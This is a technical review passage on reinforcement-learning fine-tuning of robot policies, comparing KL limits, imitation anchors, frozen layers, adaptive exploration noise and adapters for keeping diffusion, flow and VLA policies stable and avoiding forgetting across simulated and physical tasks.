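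Flow policies also start from noise, but follow a learned velocity field to the action, usually without adding any randomness on the way. Two policies with different velocities then follow different paths from the same starting noise, and the KL between their paths is infinite. Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, avoid this by using a random process that produces the pretrained policy's actions with the same probabilities. The KL between paths is then approximately

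KL(paths) = average of the sum, over sampling steps, of h·[τ/(1 − τ)]·‖v − v_ref‖²

Here τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the action), h is the size of a sampling step, and v and v_ref are the velocities of the trained and pretrained policies. This formula also gives an upper bound on the KL of the actions. A given change in velocity adds 81 times as much to the bound at τ = 0.9 as at τ = 0.1.

### Can a KL limit protect a policy from a bad critic?

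Dong and colleagues used this measure to control training that uses a critic, a network that predicts how much reward will follow an action. A critic lets the policy learn from old data, but its predictions contain errors even when the reward is correct.

The exponential tilt can amplify errors in the critic's predictions. It reweights the starting policy's actions by exp(Q/β), where Q is the critic's prediction. If each prediction is off by at most ε, the odds between two actions can be wrong by a factor of up to e^(2ε/β). With ε = 0.1, that factor is about 7 at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.02. A large β limits this distortion but leaves the policy little room to improve.

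QAM, an earlier method with a fixed coefficient, had this problem on a simulated can-moving task. Its success rate fell from over 80 per cent to almost zero, even though it limited the size of its gradients.

The new method, TRQAM, sets a KL budget and adjusts a coefficient λ after every update:

new λ = max(0, λ + step size × (measured KL − budget))

Dong and colleagues compared two ways of using λ. The external version adds a KL penalty, weighted by λ, to the loss. The built-in version puts λ into the sampling process, which changes the target the policy learns to match. The target's velocity changes by an amount proportional to 1/λ, so if the critic's signal stays the same, doubling λ halves the change and cuts the KL to roughly a quarter.

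With a budget of 0.1 nats, the built-in version kept KL close to the budget on two simulated manipulation tasks. With the external version, KL drifted well above the budget and success fell. The built-in version controlled KL better on three tasks and at six budgets. Both versions avoided the collapse that occurred with a fixed coefficient, so adjusting λ helped even when it didn't keep KL near the budget.

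Dong and colleagues explain that a strong signal from the critic can override an external penalty. Their formulas suggest another reason, which is that the external penalty needs a larger λ for the same effect. With ten sampling steps, the external λ would have to reach 20 to halve the policy's change in velocity, whereas the built-in λ only has to go from 1 to 2. Adjusting the external λ faster might have narrowed the gap.

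Across 50 simulated tasks, TRQAM averaged 68 per cent success, compared with 46 per cent for the next best method and 35 per cent for QAM. The developer still has to choose the budget. Tight budgets worked best on the four tasks the researchers examined most closely, but larger ones worked better on a puzzle with many more possible states.

### Do demonstrations make a good anchor?

Continued imitation learning can also keep a policy close to behaviour that works. *VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ten simulated tasks with Octo-small, a compact VLA.

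| Training | Demonstrations per task | Average success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 10 | 70 |
| Supervised | 100 | 89 |
| PPO alone | None | 24 |
| PPO with imitation | 10 | 93 |

With PPO alone, five of the ten tasks ended at zero success. Wang and colleagues call this collapse, but their results don't show whether the policy lost each task or never learned it. The imitation term also gave the policy information about the tasks that PPO alone didn't provide, so it may have done more than keep the policy stable.

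The set of demonstrations started with ten expert attempts, and during training the algorithm added any success by the policy that took no longer than the slowest of them. On a pushing task, keeping the set fixed at the original ten improved performance only marginally, and adding the policy's own attempts without a length limit reduced it by roughly 10 per cent. The anchor therefore worked best when the algorithm added only the policy's better attempts. The final policy also found shortcuts that the supervised one had not, such as reaching directly for a window handle instead of raising the arm first.

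Gao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Based Policy Optimization*, tested a more direct anchor on a policy that generates each action in a single step. The anchor penalises the squared distance between the trained policy's average actions and those of a frozen copy. Removing it lowered average success on simulated manipulation from 0.90 to 0.75, and the average score on simulated walking and running by 20 per cent, from 4,096 to 3,273.5.

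Unlike KL for a Gaussian policy, this anchor penalises a one-centimetre shift equally no matter how random the reference policy was. It also doesn't restrict how random the new policy can be.

*MAGNIFIED* (2026) found a similar benefit from a KL penalty when fine-tuning a multimodal language model for motion planning. A weight of 0.1 gave the fewest overlaps with other objects and the fewest departures from the road. Weights of 0.3 and 0.5 did worse, and removing the penalty harmed both planning and imitation.

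In Chen and colleagues' work, the anchor had to preserve the task itself. They trained a diffusion policy to keep a simulated arm out of part of its workspace while it pushed a T-shaped block to a target. The reward model learned from human comparisons of where the tip of the arm was, and gave no credit for delivering the block. With a small KL weight, the policy became much worse at the pushing task. With a large one, it barely changed its route. (The published objective adds the KL term instead of subtracting it, which is presumably a misprint, since larger weights kept the policy closer to the original.)

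Their chosen version lowered pushing success only from 98 to 90 per cent, though episodes took about twice as long because the arm had to go around the forbidden area. The effect of the KL weight was less clear in block stacking. The preferences there were for neat placement, which also makes a stack more stable, and success rose from 88 per cent to 92 per cent under one preference and 96 per cent under another.

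### Can an anchor hold a policy back?

Ren and colleagues' work is sometimes used as evidence against anchors, because an imitation term limited one of their policies to 53 per cent success. That was a Gaussian policy used for comparison, not the diffusion policy their method trains. They trained every policy in simulation to attach a leg to a table, then tested each one 20 times on a physical robot.

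Without the imitation term, the Gaussian policy succeeded in 88 per cent of simulated attempts but in none of the physical ones, where its movements were jittery. With the term, it succeeded in 53 per cent of simulated attempts and 50 per cent of physical ones.

The simulator's success signal accurately measured success in simulation, but it was still a proxy for success on the physical robot. The imitation term probably helped by discouraging movements that worked only in simulation. A difference between 0 and 10 successes in 20 attempts is very unlikely to be due to chance.

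The diffusion policy, trained with PPO and no imitation term, did best on the robot, succeeding in 16 of 20 attempts. Its lead over the anchored Gaussian policy could be chance with so few attempts, but the diffusion policy worked outside the simulator without an anchor.

Several features of diffusion training may have helped keep the policy stable. Ren and colleagues often froze the early denoising steps and trained only the later ones. They also set PPO's clipping threshold so that it affected 10 to 20 per cent of samples. Each denoising step pushes a noisy action back towards the demonstrations, so the policy tried varied movements that still resembled them. The diffusion policy improved in all six versions of the furniture tasks, while the Gaussian policy's success rate collapsed to zero in four of them, apart from one random seed.

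Sheng, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, also left out the KL penalty when they used GRPO to fine-tune a diffusion policy that plans a robot's route from camera images. They kept PPO's clip, froze the image-processing part of the network and most of the layers after it, and trained only 6.8 per cent of the parameters. The table shows success rates in simulated homes that the policy hadn't seen in training.

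| Version | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.0 |
| Last five layers trained | 58.7 |
| Last two layers trained | 57.3 |
| Last five layers trained, no clip | 55.3 |
| All layers trained | 52.0 |

Training all the layers erased the average gain and made results vary much more between random seeds. The frozen layers therefore seem to have partly anchored the policy to its starting point. Sheng and colleagues say that removing the KL penalty improved performance, but none of their published comparisons includes a run with the penalty. They also argue that the clip already limits how much the policy changes, but it limits only the change in each round, not the total change over training. Training lasted just eight rounds, which may have been too few for a large drift.

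On a physical four-legged robot, the fine-tuned policy completed 14 of 20 routes without a collision, compared with 10 for the original. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the test didn't include a policy with an anchor.

### Can exploration noise prevent single tasks from collapsing?

A robot policy needs some randomness to discover better actions. When Ren and colleagues trained a diffusion policy to fit a square nut onto a peg, the policy collapsed unless the noise in each denoising step had a spread of at least 0.1. They suspect that with less noise, it over-optimised on a narrow set of attempts. Too much noise, however, made its actions unreliable.

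Yardımcı and Çoğurcu (2026), in *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning*, trained SmolVLA, a 450-million-parameter flow policy, on seven simulated tasks at once and adjusted the exploration noise to the situation. Their controller used a noise scale of 0.12 when the situation was familiar and the critic confidently predicted success. It raised the scale to between 0.30 and 0.42 when the situation looked new, the predicted reward was low, or several value estimates disagreed.

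A task counted as collapsed if its success rate over the last five evaluations was less than half its starting rate. The starting policy's success rate averaged 64.8 per cent.

| Noise | Average success in three runs (%) | Runs with a collapsed task |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.25 | 31.6, 47.2, 51.0 | 2 of 3 |
| Set by a trained network | 31.7, 16.9, 26.2 | 3 of 3 |
| Set by the controller | 58.5, 56.4, 58.9 | 0 of 3 |

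The controller's noise averaged about 0.24, so it didn't protect the tasks simply by exploring less. With a lower fixed scale of 0.15, one run kept every task and the other lost two.

All nine runs still ended up performing worse than the starting policy, so the controller only limited the decline. With three runs per method, the difference in collapses between the controller and fixed noise isn't statistically significant (p = 0.40). The controller also had no clear benefit on eight other robot tasks, and did worse on two of them.

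Rounding may have limited the weight changes in all these runs. The software stored weights in a format so coarse that any update smaller than about 0.2 per cent of a weight was lost. Over three rounds of training, 96 per cent of the weights in the part that generates actions didn't change. When the researchers kept a more precise copy of the weights at the same learning rate, training collapsed on three of the seven tasks with the controller and on all seven with fixed noise. Each result comes from a single run, but they suggest that a learning rate that seems safe in a coarse format may be too high in a precise one.

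### Do robots forget old tasks when they learn new ones?

Training on tasks one after another is a harder test of whether a policy retains what it has learned, because it no longer trains on the earlier tasks. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained VLAs this way using GRPO and low-rank adapters, without adding anything to prevent forgetting. Their main model had 7 billion parameters and learned five tasks in turn from each of three LIBERO groups.

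The model forgot very little. On tasks that differ in where objects are placed, average success rose from about 57 to 81 per cent, and success on earlier tasks fell by only 0.3 points after the model trained on later ones. Forgetting was below 2 points in every task group, and also with two other VLAs in different simulators.

To find out why, the researchers removed one ingredient at a time. The last column shows success on tasks the model never trained on.

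| Version | Final success (%) | Forgetting (points) | Untrained tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.2 | 0.3 | 57.1 |
| Without adapters | 7.3 | 40.9 | 0.0 |
| Supervised instead of reinforcement learning | 29.9 | 78.7 | 1.1 |
| Small policy (12 million parameters) | 13.1 | 11.4 | 0.0 |

The forgetting column understates the damage to the small policy because it counts only losses that occur after the policy has trained on a task. By then, the small policy had lost most of what it knew at the start.

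The result for supervised training agrees with *RL's Razor*, but reinforcement learning alone wasn't enough here. Without adapters, the model lost almost everything.

Low rank probably doesn't explain the protection. Adapters of rank 512 forgot only 0.6 points, although their updates had about the same average effective rank as full fine-tuning. The total weight change was about ten times smaller with adapters, which fits the earlier point that the KL bound for adapters depends on the size of the change. Full fine-tuning might therefore also forget less at a lower learning rate.

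Hu and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that full fine-tuning changed a few layers far more than the rest. The number of independent directions in which the weights changed varied about five times as much between layers with full fine-tuning as with rank-512 adapters.

Extra protection against forgetting mostly hindered learning, because there was so little forgetting to prevent. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, raised average success by only 9 points, compared with 24 for plain training, and did not reduce forgetting.

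Luo and colleagues, by contrast, found that their vision-language models forgot a lot under GRPO. Their tasks ranged from medical images to financial charts, whereas the robot tasks within each group were much more alike. A robot that learned cooking after warehouse work might forget more than the robots in these experiments did.

### When does an anchor help?

An anchor helps most when the starting policy does something valuable that the reward doesn't measure. In *FDPP* this was performing the original task, and in the table-leg experiment it was moving in a way a physical robot could reproduce. An anchor also helps when the policy is trained with an unreliable critic.

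A fixed reference helps less when the starting policy is weak, because learning then requires a lot of drift. To succeed in every episode, a policy that starts at 80 per cent success must drift by 0.22 nats of KL per episode, while one that starts at 5 per cent must drift by 3 nats. If the KL can't exceed 1 nat per episode, the weaker policy can't get beyond about 56 per cent success. For a weak policy, a set of demonstrations that grows by adding the policy's own successes is a better choice than a fixed reference.

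If adapters, frozen layers or a low learning rate already keep training stable, a strong anchor may only do harm. In the peg-insertion runs of *ADEPT*, adding one to stable training cut success to zero. It therefore makes sense to try those restraints first, track the success rate of each task, and add a weak anchor if any of these rates starts to fall. For a policy trained in simulation, the tracking should include some attempts on the physical robot, since Ren and colleagues found that the unanchored Gaussian policy looked better than the anchored one in simulation but not on hardware.
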